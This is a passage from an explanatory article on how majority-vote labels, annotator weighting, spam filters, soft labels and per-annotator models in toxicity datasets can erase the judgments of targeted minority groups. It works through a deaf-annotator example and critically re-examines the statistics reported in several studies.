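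A large panel gives a good estimate of the most common opinion in the pool of annotators. That estimate is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether ordinary readers will object to a comment, provided that the annotators resemble those readers. However, it does not show whether the comment offends the people it is about.

### Weighting and removing annotators

Many dataset builders do not trust all their annotators equally, because some people click at random to earn money faster. Several statistical methods give careless annotators less weight. The best-known, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) calls it the foundation of many later methods.

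The calculation can start by provisionally treating the majority labels as true and counting how often each annotator departs from them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with fewer departures, and repeats both steps until the numbers stabilize. Because the calculation uses only the ratings, an annotator's "accuracy" largely measures agreement with the other annotators.

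The simplest version gives each annotator one accuracy figure, *p*, and weights their votes by the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose that a fifth of the posts in a dataset resemble the head teacher comment, that the method labels all of them "not toxic", and that deaf annotators match that label 20 per cent of the time and hearing annotators 70 per cent. On the remaining posts, everyone matches the method's label 90 per cent of the time. The estimated accuracies are then 76 per cent for deaf annotators and 86 per cent for hearing ones, so a deaf annotator's vote counts for less than two thirds of a hearing annotator's. Deaf annotators were already outnumbered, and the lower weight applies even to posts about deafness, where they may know more than their hearing colleagues.

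The size of this effect depends on the dataset. If only one post in a hundred concerns deaf people, the deaf annotators' accuracy hardly drops, and weighting gives them about as much influence as a simple vote would. The loss grows when a dataset contains many posts about one group, as hate speech datasets often do.

MACE, a later method from 2013, leaves even less room for honest disagreement. According to Fleisig and colleagues, it assumes that for each answer the annotator either gives the correct label or is "spamming", which means picking an answer from personal habit, such as always choosing "no". MACE's creators deliberately simplified the first case to concentrate on spam, but this means that a sincere answer that differs from the inferred label can only count as spam.

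*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority, and 500 items with five ratings each. The two groups held opposite opinions on some items, called divisive here, and each annotator sometimes answered at random. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and two other methods all recovered the majority group's opinions well, but they became steadily worse at recovering the minority's as the share of divisive items rose. By the binomial formula, if no one answered at random, a majority vote of five annotators from this pool would side with the minority on only about 6 per cent of divisive items.

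Ivey and colleagues then changed one assumption of MACE. Their method, NUTMEG, uses each annotator's group to infer a separate true label for each group. In the simulation, it recovered most of the minority's opinions without a significant loss for the majority. It was also better at spotting careless annotators. Its estimates of competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Some of the annotators MACE rated as poor were evidently reliable members of the minority.

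The method still needs enough answers from the smaller group. When the minority made up 30 per cent of the pool, five ratings per item were enough for 92 per cent accuracy on its opinions, but at 10 per cent, more than 15 would have been needed. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure each group is covered, because raising the total number of ratings is an inefficient way to get answers from a small group.

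This result depends on the simulation's assumption that each group has one opinion per item and that every careful member shares it. On real offensiveness ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did not predict the groups' answers significantly better than classifiers trained on majority labels. Ivey and colleagues conclude that the groups in that dataset, which they defined by characteristics such as age and race, did not differ systematically. NUTMEG did help on politeness ratings. Weighting can therefore erase a group's judgment where the group has a distinct one, but real data are needed to determine how often groups do.

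Some dataset builders also remove annotators whose answers look unreliable. Fleisig and colleagues studied whom such filters catch, which required datasets that still contained the ratings of known spammers. Only two of the 22 they considered qualified. One was part of DICES, in which 123 people rated chatbot conversations, and the other was a survey of 207 crowd workers about their working experiences. The original researchers had identified 19 of the raters and 40 of the workers as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by three measures of reliability, including MACE's competence score and average agreement with other annotators, and removed people starting with the lowest ranked.

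On DICES, the MACE and agreement-score filters separated spammers from genuine raters most accurately when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. When filters removed more than about 5 per cent of annotators, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators, because the filters were removing people who merely disagreed.

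Real spammers were less random than spam filters assume. Most answered much like anyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. In Civil Comments, where 8 per cent of comments are toxic, an annotator who always clicked "not toxic" would match 92 per cent of the labels. A careful deaf annotator who sometimes objects to comments that others accept could easily match fewer labels.

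Fleisig and colleagues did not check whether the dissenters whom the filters removed came from particular demographic groups, and two datasets are a narrow basis for general advice. The risk to targeted groups follows from how the filters work. Dataset builders can reduce it by judging annotators by evidence other than agreement, such as the time they spend on the task or their answers to unambiguous test questions. But builders may have little incentive to do so, because removing dissenters raises the agreement scores that many researchers report as a sign of quality, as Munir and colleagues point out.

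### What real labels show

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each annotator's answers with the existing majority labels for the same texts in datasets of hate speech, sentiment and emotion. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The majority labels represented some annotators far better than others. When annotators judged whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3. In the sentiment data, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority label.

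Low agreement may only mean that an annotator was careless, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared demographic groups. They could do this only for the sentiment data, where annotators had judged whether texts were positive or negative. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

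The formula predicts a gap in this direction when the pool has more white annotators, but the result is weak evidence about toxicity. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so many Black annotators agreed with the majority label more than many white annotators did. The sentiment data came from a study of age-related bias, and nobody had matched texts to annotators by race. The statistical test also appears to have used about 2,390 observations, which is hard to reconcile with 1,481 annotators. The comparison leaves out every group with fewer than 50 members, including two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator. Majority vote is likely to serve such tiny groups worst, but no analysis of this kind can include them.

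A group's low agreement with the majority label is more likely to reflect a real difference in judgment if its members agree with one another, since carelessness would not produce that pattern. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a preliminary analysis of a dataset of tweets. Overall agreement was low, at 0.25 on a kappa-type measure, but several demographic groups had high internal agreement and differed significantly from the majority opinion.

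Other evidence concerns how narrow the votes are. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five judgments, each either offensive or not offensive, on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 American election and Black Lives Matter.

| Vote | Majority label "not offensive" | Majority label "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 34% | 8% |
| 4 to 1 | 19% | 10% |
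| 3 to 2 | 16% | 13% |

For about 28 per cent of the tweets, the vote was three to two, so one changed vote in the majority would have reversed the label. Half of the tweets labelled "not offensive" had offended at least one of the five annotators. Once the builder keeps only the majority label, these tweets look the same as those that offended nobody.

The 28 per cent overstates how common close votes are on Twitter, because Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately chose many tweets on which five classifiers disagreed. They estimated that about 12 per cent of the 400,000 tweets they sampled from would split three to two. For a post like the head teacher comment, the formula predicts such a split 54 per cent of the time, so posts that divide a targeted group from everyone else should be heavily represented among the close votes.

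Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the close votes. Leonardelli and colleagues included test tweets on which three expert linguists agreed, and they discarded the work of annotators who got fewer than 70 per cent of these right. They also trained classifiers on only the closely divided tweets, once with the majority labels and once with random labels. The classifiers did clearly better with the majority labels, so even a three-to-two vote carries some information about how people read a tweet.

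When Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets that had closely divided annotators, they found missing context, anger with no clear target and many rhetorical questions. In one tweet, the writer asked whether the police officer would have treated George Floyd as violently if he had been white. Black and white annotators might well read that question differently, but nobody can check, because the published data do not show which annotator gave which answer.

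Oesterling and colleagues did know their raters' demographics, and looked for content that the majority label leaves out. For each demographic group in DICES, they fitted their readable rules to the group's majority label and compared them with rules fitted to the majority label of the whole pool. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the whole pool considered safe. A model trained on the whole pool's majority labels would not learn these rules.

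The groups' own rules captured less of the disagreement for white raters, women, raters with a college degree and the youngest raters. Oesterling and colleagues note that these were the largest groups in their categories, so the overall vote already resembled their views. Chance may account for part of this pattern. The majority among 13 multiracial raters will shift more from one conversation to the next than the majority among the whole pool, so the two will disagree more often even if the multiracial raters hold the same mix of opinions as everyone else.

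Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each group's rules to those fitted to the overall majority, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers unsafe. This would recover some missed harm but would not correct amplified harm, because every rule can only make a conversation count as less safe. If hearing raters considered the comedian's joke unsafe and deaf raters did not, the combined model would flag it.

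## What a classifier learns from the majority label

Once the comment about the head teacher has the label "not toxic", a developer can use it to train a classifier. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty for scores that are far from the labels. The usual penalty is called *cross-entropy*. For a text with label *y* (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic) and score *p*, it is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

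If the label is 0, only the second term remains. The penalty is then close to zero for a score near 0 and grows without limit as the score approaches 1.

The formula includes the label but not the votes behind it. If five annotators clear one comment unanimously and another by three votes to two, *y* is 0 for both. If the classifier gives both comments the same score, they incur the same penalty and push the classifier in the same direction by the same amount.

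### What the score comes to mean

Suppose that the training data contain many backhanded compliments like the one about the head teacher, each rated by its own panel of five from a pool that is 13 per cent deaf. With the probabilities assumed in the previous section, 26 per cent of these comments get a toxic majority label. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, it has to give them all the same score. When a share *m* of similar texts has the label "toxic", their average penalty is

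−[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when *p* equals *m*. The best score for the compliments is therefore 0.26. A classifier trained on majority labels estimates how likely it is that most of a panel would say "toxic".

By the same calculation, the best score for posts like the deaf comedian's joke is 0.88. This score and the 0.26 for the compliments are both further from the deaf annotators' judgment than the average opinion of the whole pool is. Among deaf annotators, 80 per cent judge the compliments toxic and 30 per cent the jokes, compared with 36.5 and 73.5 per cent of the whole pool. If a classifier agreed with deaf readers at the start, training would move it away from their judgment, because a score of 0.8 for the compliments would bring an average penalty of 1.25 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.57 for a score of 0.26.

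A cut-off then makes the loss complete. About a quarter of the compliments have a toxic label in the training data, but the classifier scores them all at 0.26. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags none of them. It also flags every joke like the comedian's, although 12 per cent of panels would have cleared such a joke.

Real classifiers only approximate this. They learn details that separate one compliment from another, and long training can push scores towards 0 or 1 whatever the vote was. Still, their predictions on disputed posts tend to match the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a match for roughly 70 per cent of predictions on such posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset.

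### One model, three sets of labels

The most direct way to measure what a classifier loses by training on majority labels is to train the same model on different people's labels. Suvarna and colleagues did this with the *ModelCitizens* data, in which three ingroup and three outgroup annotators rated each post. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, on 6,153 posts with the ingroup's labels, the outgroup's labels, or a majority vote of both. They then tested each version on 669 other posts, using the ingroup's labels as the correct answers.

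| Training labels | Accuracy on ingroup labels | Correct posts out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% | 430 |
| Outgroup | 72.3% | 484 |
| Ingroup and outgroup combined | 74.9% | 501 |
| Ingroup | 75.2% | 503 |

The gap between combined and ingroup labels is about two of the 669 test posts, which gives little support to Suvarna and colleagues' conclusion that combined labels dilute the ingroup's signal. With that many posts, an accuracy near 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points either way. Comparing two models on the same posts is more precise, but a difference of two posts still could not be statistically significant. The researchers report no repeated training runs, and a second run could easily change the result by more than two posts.

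The near-tie does not show that majority vote is harmless. Half of the annotators behind the combined labels belonged to the targeted group, which is rare in practice. Many ordinary panels include no ingroup annotators, so their majority labels are probably closer to the outgroup's labels than to the combined ones. The combined labels were also steadier because they drew on six answers per post, compared with three for the ingroup's labels, and this may have offset some of the outgroup's influence.

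The comparison between ingroup and outgroup labels is therefore more relevant to ordinary datasets. The gap there is 2.9 points, or about 19 posts, which suggests a real loss but does not establish one. The gap would pass the usual test of significance if there were fewer than about 94 posts that only one of the two models got right. The paper does not give this number, and it could well be higher, since the two groups of annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of all posts.

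Outgroup labels still raised accuracy by eight points over the original model, almost three quarters of the improvement from ingroup labels. Much of what the model needed to learn was evidently common to both groups or related to the format of the task. These figures are averages over eight targeted groups, and they do not show whether ingroup labels corrected both missed and amplified harm.

### The answer that fewest annotators gave

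In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) gave each post the label that the fewest annotators had chosen instead of the majority label, or the shared label if everyone agreed. They call this the minority label, but "minority" refers only to the count of votes. They did not know whether the dissenters were women, so their results are about training on dissenting labels in general, not on the labels of a targeted group.

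They used two datasets about sexism. One has about 5,700 tweets with five ratings each, and annotators were unanimous on 66 per cent of them. Replacing majority with minority labels raised the share of sexist tweets in the test data only from 31.5 to 34.3 per cent. This small change implies that the dissenters were not simply more sensitive to sexism. They alone saw it in roughly 18 per cent of tweets, while only the majority saw it in roughly 16 per cent.

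The models trained on the two sets of labels differed much more than the labels did. RoBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt into classifiers, marked 28.3 per cent of tweets as sexist after training on majority labels and 48.6 per cent after training on minority labels. BERT, an older model, shifted in the same direction, but by less. Pandya and colleagues regard this as evidence that models amplify the bias in their labels.

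Contradictory training labels may explain part of the shift. Minority labels differ from majority labels only on the tweets that annotators disagreed on, so a borderline tweet can be marked sexist while a slightly worse one is not. RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 100, was 84 with majority labels and 68 with minority labels. A model trained on contradictory examples will give many tweets middling scores, and a slight shift in those scores moves many tweets across the cut-off.

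The other dataset gives better evidence that training can make a classifier neglect rare labels that remained after the majority vote. It contains 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit with three ratings each, and sorts sexist posts into eleven categories. Under majority vote, 3.3 per cent of the sexist posts in the test data counted as condescending explanations or unwelcome advice. Both models, trained on majority labels, used that category for only 0.15 per cent of posts. The category for supporting the mistreatment of individual women made up 2.8 per cent of the labels but less than 1 per cent of either model's predictions. When only a few posts of a certain kind have a rare label, a more common label is always the safer guess, just as "not toxic" was for every compliment.

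Pandya and colleagues also sampled 100 disputed posts from each dataset to check whether the dissenting answers made sense. An expert judged the minority answer valid for 69 per cent of the tweets and 76 per cent of the Gab and Reddit posts. The standard was lenient, since an answer counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it. In the Gab and Reddit data, most of the valid disagreements arose because a post fitted several categories and annotators could pick only one. In the tweets, compliments were a common source of disagreement. One tweet compared women to delicate flowers deserving tender care, which some annotators may have taken as praise and others as a stereotype.

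### Wikipedia comments

An earlier experiment, reported in *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018), separates the effect of training labels from the effect of test labels. The researchers used 159,686 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each with ten ratings, from a total of 4,301 annotators. After they removed 50 suspected spammers, only 0.09 per cent of the annotators, about four people, agreed with the majority label every time.

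The researchers then trained a simple classifier that bases its prediction on the words in a comment. They resampled the data so that comments with high and low agreement were equally common, and measured accuracy in two ways:

| Training labels | Accuracy on majority labels | Accuracy on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Individual | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Individual, with each annotator's age, gender and education | 0.77 | 0.70 |

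In the study by Balayn and colleagues, the classifier was about six points less accurate on individual annotators' labels than on majority labels, whichever labels it learned from. This gap mostly reflects how much the annotators disagreed, because a single decision per comment cannot match all ten people when they gave different answers. Balayn and colleagues instead see it as a sign that the classifier is biased towards the majority.

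Changing the training labels made a difference of only one point, and the arithmetic above explains why. For the compliments, a classifier trained on individual labels learns the share of annotators who say "toxic", 36.5 per cent, while one trained on majority labels learns 26 per cent. Both figures are below one half, so the decision is the same as long as the cut-off is 0.5 and the classifier has no information about whose opinion to predict.

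Adding annotators' personal details did not raise overall accuracy either. However, when Balayn and colleagues sorted annotators by how often they disagreed with the majority, they found that the models worked best for those who usually agreed with it. In the resampled data, adding personal details improved accuracy for annotators who often disagreed. The researchers call their results preliminary. The data also lacked annotators' ethnicity, which the researchers list among the main influences on what people find offensive, and nobody had matched annotators to comments about their own group.

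### How the test hides the loss

Developers usually test a classifier on texts set aside from the same dataset, labelled by the same majority vote. A test set might contain 1,000 comments, including 50 that most deaf readers find toxic and most annotators do not. A classifier that reproduces every majority label would score 100 per cent, even though most deaf readers would disagree with it on those 50. A second classifier that differs only in giving the deaf readers' answer on those 50 would score 95 per cent. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will discard the one that serves deaf readers better. Munir and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that accuracy measured against a single truth can hide much worse performance for marginalised users.

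In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how far such tests overstate performance. They tried to remove careless answers, then compared a classifier's decision on each comment with individual annotators' *primary labels*. An annotator's primary label is the answer that person would give most often if they could rate the same comment many times without remembering it.

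They first estimate how often people depart from their own primary label. Suppose an annotator does so with probability *p* each time. When the same person rates a comment twice, the answers conflict if exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability

r = 2p(1 − p)

Researchers can observe *r* in any dataset that contains repeated ratings and solve for *p*:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

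Civil Comments has 100,696 repeated ratings. Gordon and colleagues grouped its comments by how the votes split, because people contradict themselves more often on contested comments. On comments where 55 to 60 per cent of annotators agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, so *p* is about 0.176.

The next step removes the estimated slips from the votes. With two possible answers, the adjusted share for each is

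(observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

or zero if the result is negative. For a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, this gives about 65 per cent toxic and 35 per cent not toxic. (The worked example in the paper arrives at 54 and 28 per cent, which does not follow from its own formula.) Finally, the researchers draw ten labels per comment at random from the adjusted shares and compute the usual measures, checking one prediction against all ten labels.

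They applied this test to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label, and to a real one built on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. *Precision* is the share of "toxic" predictions that match the test labels, and *recall* is the share of toxic labels that the classifier catches. *ROC AUC* is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

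| Classifier | Test labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect majority predictor | Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect majority predictor | Adjusted individual | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Competition model | Majority | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Competition model | Adjusted individual | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The recall figures matter most for missed harm. Even a classifier that predicted every majority label correctly would miss about half of the cases in which an individual annotator considered a comment toxic. The competition model is old, but better models trained on the same labels would not improve this result, because it already assumes perfect prediction of the majority label. The perfect predictor lost far less accuracy on tasks with clearer answers, scoring 91 per cent on a set of ordinary photographs and more than 99 per cent on choosing the right meaning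 of an ambiguous word. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, quotes Gordon as saying that near-perfect scores lead some people to treat toxicity models as a black box.

The figures depend on how much disagreement the method counts as error. If it counts none, the perfect predictor's recall falls to 0.413, and with an alternative estimate of the slip rate it rises to 0.623. Gordon and colleagues checked their correction on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times. It closed only about 27 per cent of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy based on each person's most common answer. The perfect predictor has the best accuracy any classifier could achieve but not the best ROC AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe its results as the best possible. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object would have a higher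 ROC AUC than one that only outputs yes or no.

More seriously, the correction can erase the objections of a small targeted group. If one annotator in ten objects to a comment and the estimated slip rate is 12 per cent, the average in Civil Comments, the formula sets the share of objections to zero. This happens even if the objector is the only deaf person on the panel and would give the same answer every time. The slip rate is probably lower for comments on which nearly everyone agrees, which reduces the risk, but the method cannot distinguish a consistent minority from scattered mistakes.

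Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives each annotator one vote, which puts minorities at a disadvantage. The easiest way to raise the adjusted score is still to match the largest group's answers. The measure shows how many people a classifier fails, but not whether those people belong to the targeted group. To find that out, a developer has to score the classifier separately against that group's answers.

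### Scores for each group

Some later researchers do test by group. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares predicted with actual ratings for individual annotators and breaks the results down by annotator group. It also measures whether the predicted spread of opinions matches the real one, which is impossible in a test against majority labels. Its model performed at least as well as three earlier methods across the groups, although on toxicity it was about level with them. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) store both the annotator's group and the targeted group with every label. A test on such data can isolate deaf people's judgments of comments about deafness, whereas a breakdown by annotator group alone would mix these with their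 judgments of all other comments.

Testing a classifier separately for each group takes a lot of data. Suvarna and colleagues trained a version of Llama on ingroup labels, and its scores ranged from 67.6 per cent on posts about Latino people to 85 per cent on posts about women. Their test set averages 84 posts per group, so the margin of error for a single group is about nine points either way. That is three times the overall difference in score between training on ingroup labels and training on outgroup labels. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 800 test posts about each group, all with several ingroup ratings.

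## Training on soft labels and on individual annotators

A dataset builder who has kept all five answers to the comment about the head teacher can train a classifier on them in two ways. *Soft-label training* teaches it to predict the share of annotators who said "toxic". A *per-annotator model* predicts each annotator's answer separately. Both preserve more of the disagreement than a majority label, but neither guarantees that the output will reflect the deaf annotator's judgment.

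### Fitting the share of votes

Soft-label training usually keeps the cross-entropy penalty and replaces the yes-or-no label *y* with the share *t* of annotators who called the text toxic:

−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

For the comment about the head teacher, *t* is 0.2, and the penalty is lowest when the classifier's score is also 0.2. Some researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty. It equals cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the votes, so the best score is the same.

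A developer could instead treat the five answers as five separate training examples. Averaging their penalties gives the formula above, so the two procedures are equivalent if every text has the same number of ratings and the classifier has no information about who gave which answer.

Across many backhanded compliments like this one, the share of annotators who call the comment toxic averages 0.365. A classifier trained on these shares therefore learns to give such comments a score near 0.365, instead of the 0.26 it learns from majority labels. With a cut-off of 0.5, it still labels them all non-toxic.

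Like the soft label, the score does not show who objects. Suppose that 36.5 per cent of deaf annotators and the same share of hearing annotators dislike a sarcastic remark about a football manager. The soft label for such remarks also averages 0.365, although opinion about them is unrelated to deafness. A developer who wants to protect deaf readers cannot tell from the score that the compliments need different treatment.

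Testing against soft labels has the same limitation. A classifier that scores the compliments at 0.365 gets an average cross-entropy of 0.656, the lowest possible value for that spread of votes. A score of 0.26 raises the cross-entropy only to 0.683, so losing more than a quarter of the recorded dissent hardly affects the result. A score of 0.8, which matches deaf opinion, raises it to 1.10, because the test measures agreement with the whole pool, which is mostly hearing.

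### A dataset in which the targeted group was half the pool

The Learning with Disagreements competitions have made soft labels a common standard for testing. The organisers release datasets with individual annotators' answers, and teams compete to predict the answers to new texts. The first edition, in 2021, included both text and images, and its only subjective task was recognising humour. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition, which covered hate speech, sexism, abuse of chatbots and offensive tweets. Thirty teams submitted predictions, and the organisers ranked them by cross-entropy against the soft labels.

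HS-Brexit, one of the four datasets, is unusually relevant to targeted groups because three of its six annotators were Muslim immigrants living in the United Kingdom. The other three formed a control group. All six labelled the same 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech. Whenever everyone in one group disagreed with everyone in the other, the Muslim immigrants saw hate and the control group did not, so each of these splits was a case of missed harm. With only three people in each group, the pattern could partly reflect who the researchers happened to recruit.

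The organisers broke three-to-three ties at random, so the single label for these tweets matched the Muslim annotators' judgment only about half the time. The soft label is always 0.5, which preserves the disagreement that the single label leaves out. But it would also be 0.5 if the six annotators had split evenly in a way unrelated to their group.

The two highest-ranked teams used soft-label training, but so did some of the lowest-ranked. The top seven teams did not publish full descriptions of their systems, so the ranking does not show that soft-label training caused their success.

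Leonardelli and colleagues also examined yes-or-no predictions from the 14 best systems. On the most divided texts, these predictions differed from the majority label 46 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. But when a vote is almost even, the majority label is itself not much better than random, so low accuracy on such texts is weak evidence about whether a system has learned the views on either side.

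### One output per annotator

The best-known per-annotator model comes from *Dealing with Disagreements*. It has two parts. A *text encoder*, in this case the language model BERT, converts a text *x* into a list of numbers, *h(x)*. Each annotator *a* then has an *output layer*, a small set of weights *w*ₐ and a constant *c*ₐ, which converts those numbers into a prediction of that annotator's answer. For a yes-or-no question it can take the form

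pₐ(x) = σ(wₐ · h(x) + cₐ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. All annotators share the encoder, but each has their own output layer.

The training penalty adds up the errors for every answer in the dataset:

L = −Σₓ Σₐ [yₐ log pₐ(x) + (1 − yₐ) log(1 − pₐ(x))]

The inner sum covers only the annotators who labelled text *x*, so no annotator has to label every text. An error in predicting annotator A's label changes her output layer and the shared encoder, but not the other annotators' output layers.

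Such a model can represent differences between annotators that a soft label leaves out. With enough answers, its outputs for the compliments could approach 0.8 for the deaf annotators and 0.3 for the hearing annotators. The developer would not need to know who is deaf, because training only requires each answer to be linked to an anonymous annotator number. However, somebody would have to know which outputs belong to deaf annotators to find out what they think.

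In the original experiments, the model performed as well as or better than a classifier trained on combined labels. This overall result does not show how well the model predicted annotators who often dissented. A practical advantage of the shared encoder is that each annotator's output can use what the encoder has learned from posts the others labelled.

Training a separate model for each annotator avoids the influence of a shared encoder, but each model then learns only from the posts its annotator labelled. This can work when a few people label everything. Shahriar and Solorio (2023), in *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, trained one BERT model per annotator for HS-Brexit and for an Arabic dataset about sexism, and averaged the predictions. They report a cross-entropy of 0.169 on HS-Brexit, compared with 0.309 for direct training on soft labels, and 0.268 on the Arabic data, compared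 with 0.575. They suggest that direct training mainly captures how intensely derogatory a text is, because it ignores the annotators' individual patterns.

That explanation is reasonable, but the scores look too good. Both averaged results would have beaten every official entry in the competition, where the best scores were 0.235 and 0.469, yet the pair submitted their direct-training results. When they added each annotator's ratings of the same tweets for offensiveness and aggression, the HS-Brexit score fell to 0.083. The annotators disagreed on 31 per cent of the dataset's tweets, so even a model that predicted the split of votes on every tweet perfectly would have a cross-entropy of at least 0.14. Unless the 168 test tweets were much less disputed than the rest, the researchers cannot have used the competition's measure for that result. The comparison between the two methods is therefore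 weak evidence.

### Grouping annotators who agree

Many datasets have too many annotators, and too few answers from some of them, for a separate model of each annotator to work. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets in which one annotator had labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676. They clustered annotators by how often they gave the same answers, took a majority vote within each cluster, and trained the model to predict the clusters' labels. The method needs only anonymous annotator IDs. Where the same few people had labelled every text, the researchers treated each annotator as a cluster.

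Across 13 hate speech datasets, mostly in African languages, a shared encoder with one output per cluster had an average F1 score of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels. Part of the gap probably comes from failed training runs. On isiZulu, the classifier trained on majority labels scored only 21.0, about what it would get by giving every post the same label. Without isiZulu, the averages are 72.6 and 64.6.

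Belay and colleagues took a majority vote among the clusters' outputs and scored it against the majority label. Their results therefore suggest that modelling disagreement can help a classifier predict the majority label, but they do not show that the final output preserved any minority's judgment. If deaf annotators formed one of three clusters, the other two would still outvote them. They might not form a cluster at all, because the method groups annotators by their agreement over the whole dataset. When few texts concern deafness, the clusters will depend much more on how strict annotators are in general than on their views about deaf people.

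### Three kinds of training on the same posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* makes a more direct comparison, testing three BERT classifiers on HateXplain. Three annotators had labelled each post in that dataset as hate speech, offensive or normal. One classifier learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a shared encoder and 106 outputs, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts, and the researchers averaged its outputs to get a single prediction.

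The annotators disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 test posts:

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | 106 annotator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Match with a minority annotator on disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Confidence on boundary errors | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The paper presents the low accuracy on disputed posts as evidence that all three methods fail to recover what majority vote discards. It never defines accuracy, but the results make sense only if the correct answer is the majority label. The paper treats each disputed post as having exactly one correct label, and its breakdown assigns each post to a single category. By that standard, a classifier that gave the dissenting annotator's answer to every disputed post would have an accuracy of zero. The drop from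 57.9 to 54.5 per cent may have occurred because the annotator outputs matched the dissenters more often, so it does not show that those outputs failed to capture minority views.

The relevant measure is how often a classifier matches the minority annotators. Classifiers using soft labels and those using annotator outputs each matched them on about 16 more posts out of 950 than classifiers using majority labels, which is too few to establish an improvement. On a two-to-one vote, picking one of the three labels at random would match the dissenter a third of the time, slightly more often than any of the classifiers did.

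These figures also correct the paper's statement that roughly 70 per cent of predictions on disputed posts match the majority label. In the table, 57.9 per cent of predictions from the classifier trained on majority labels match the majority, 29.1 per cent match a minority annotator, and 13 per cent match no annotator. For the annotator outputs, the share matching no annotator is about 15 per cent. These outputs matched the majority label on about 32 fewer posts than the majority-trained classifier did. Roughly half of that difference went to dissenters' labels and half to labels that no annotator had chosen.

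The averaging makes it hard to tell what the 106 outputs learned. The output for a dissenting annotator might predict her answers well, but it contributes less than 1 per cent of the average. The researchers acknowledge that averaging can hide minority predictions that individual outputs have learned. Comparing each output with its own annotator's answers would test whether this happened, but they did not report one.

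Confidence changed much more than the answers did. On "boundary" posts, where annotators split between hate speech and offensive and nobody chose normal, the classifier trained on majority labels gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.710. The average was 0.648 with soft labels and 0.495 with annotator outputs. Lower confidence is useful if a platform sends uncertain cases to a human moderator. But the drop follows fairly directly from the methods, because a two-to-one vote gives a soft label of at most 0.67, and averaging outputs that favour different answers produces middling probabilities.

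Boundary posts make up 43 per cent of the disputed posts. Annotators all judged these posts at least offensive and disagreed only about their severity, so the posts involve neither missed nor amplified harm in the broad sense of toxicity. Disputes in which at least one annotator chose "normal" are more relevant, but the paper gives no separate results for them.

In many of the boundary disputes, annotators apparently noticed the same insult but judged its severity differently, so carelessness does not seem to explain most of them. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 58 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators, so nobody can check whether the dissenters belonged to the groups that the posts attacked.

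### Which annotators the models predict badly

Lowmanstone and colleagues examined individual annotators directly, using 46 datasets and 15 algorithms. Some of the datasets concern toxicity or hate speech, and others concern subjects such as humour, emotion and politeness. Five of the algorithms were per-annotator models of the kind described above, each with a different text encoder. The others included simple averages and methods that online shops use to recommend products.

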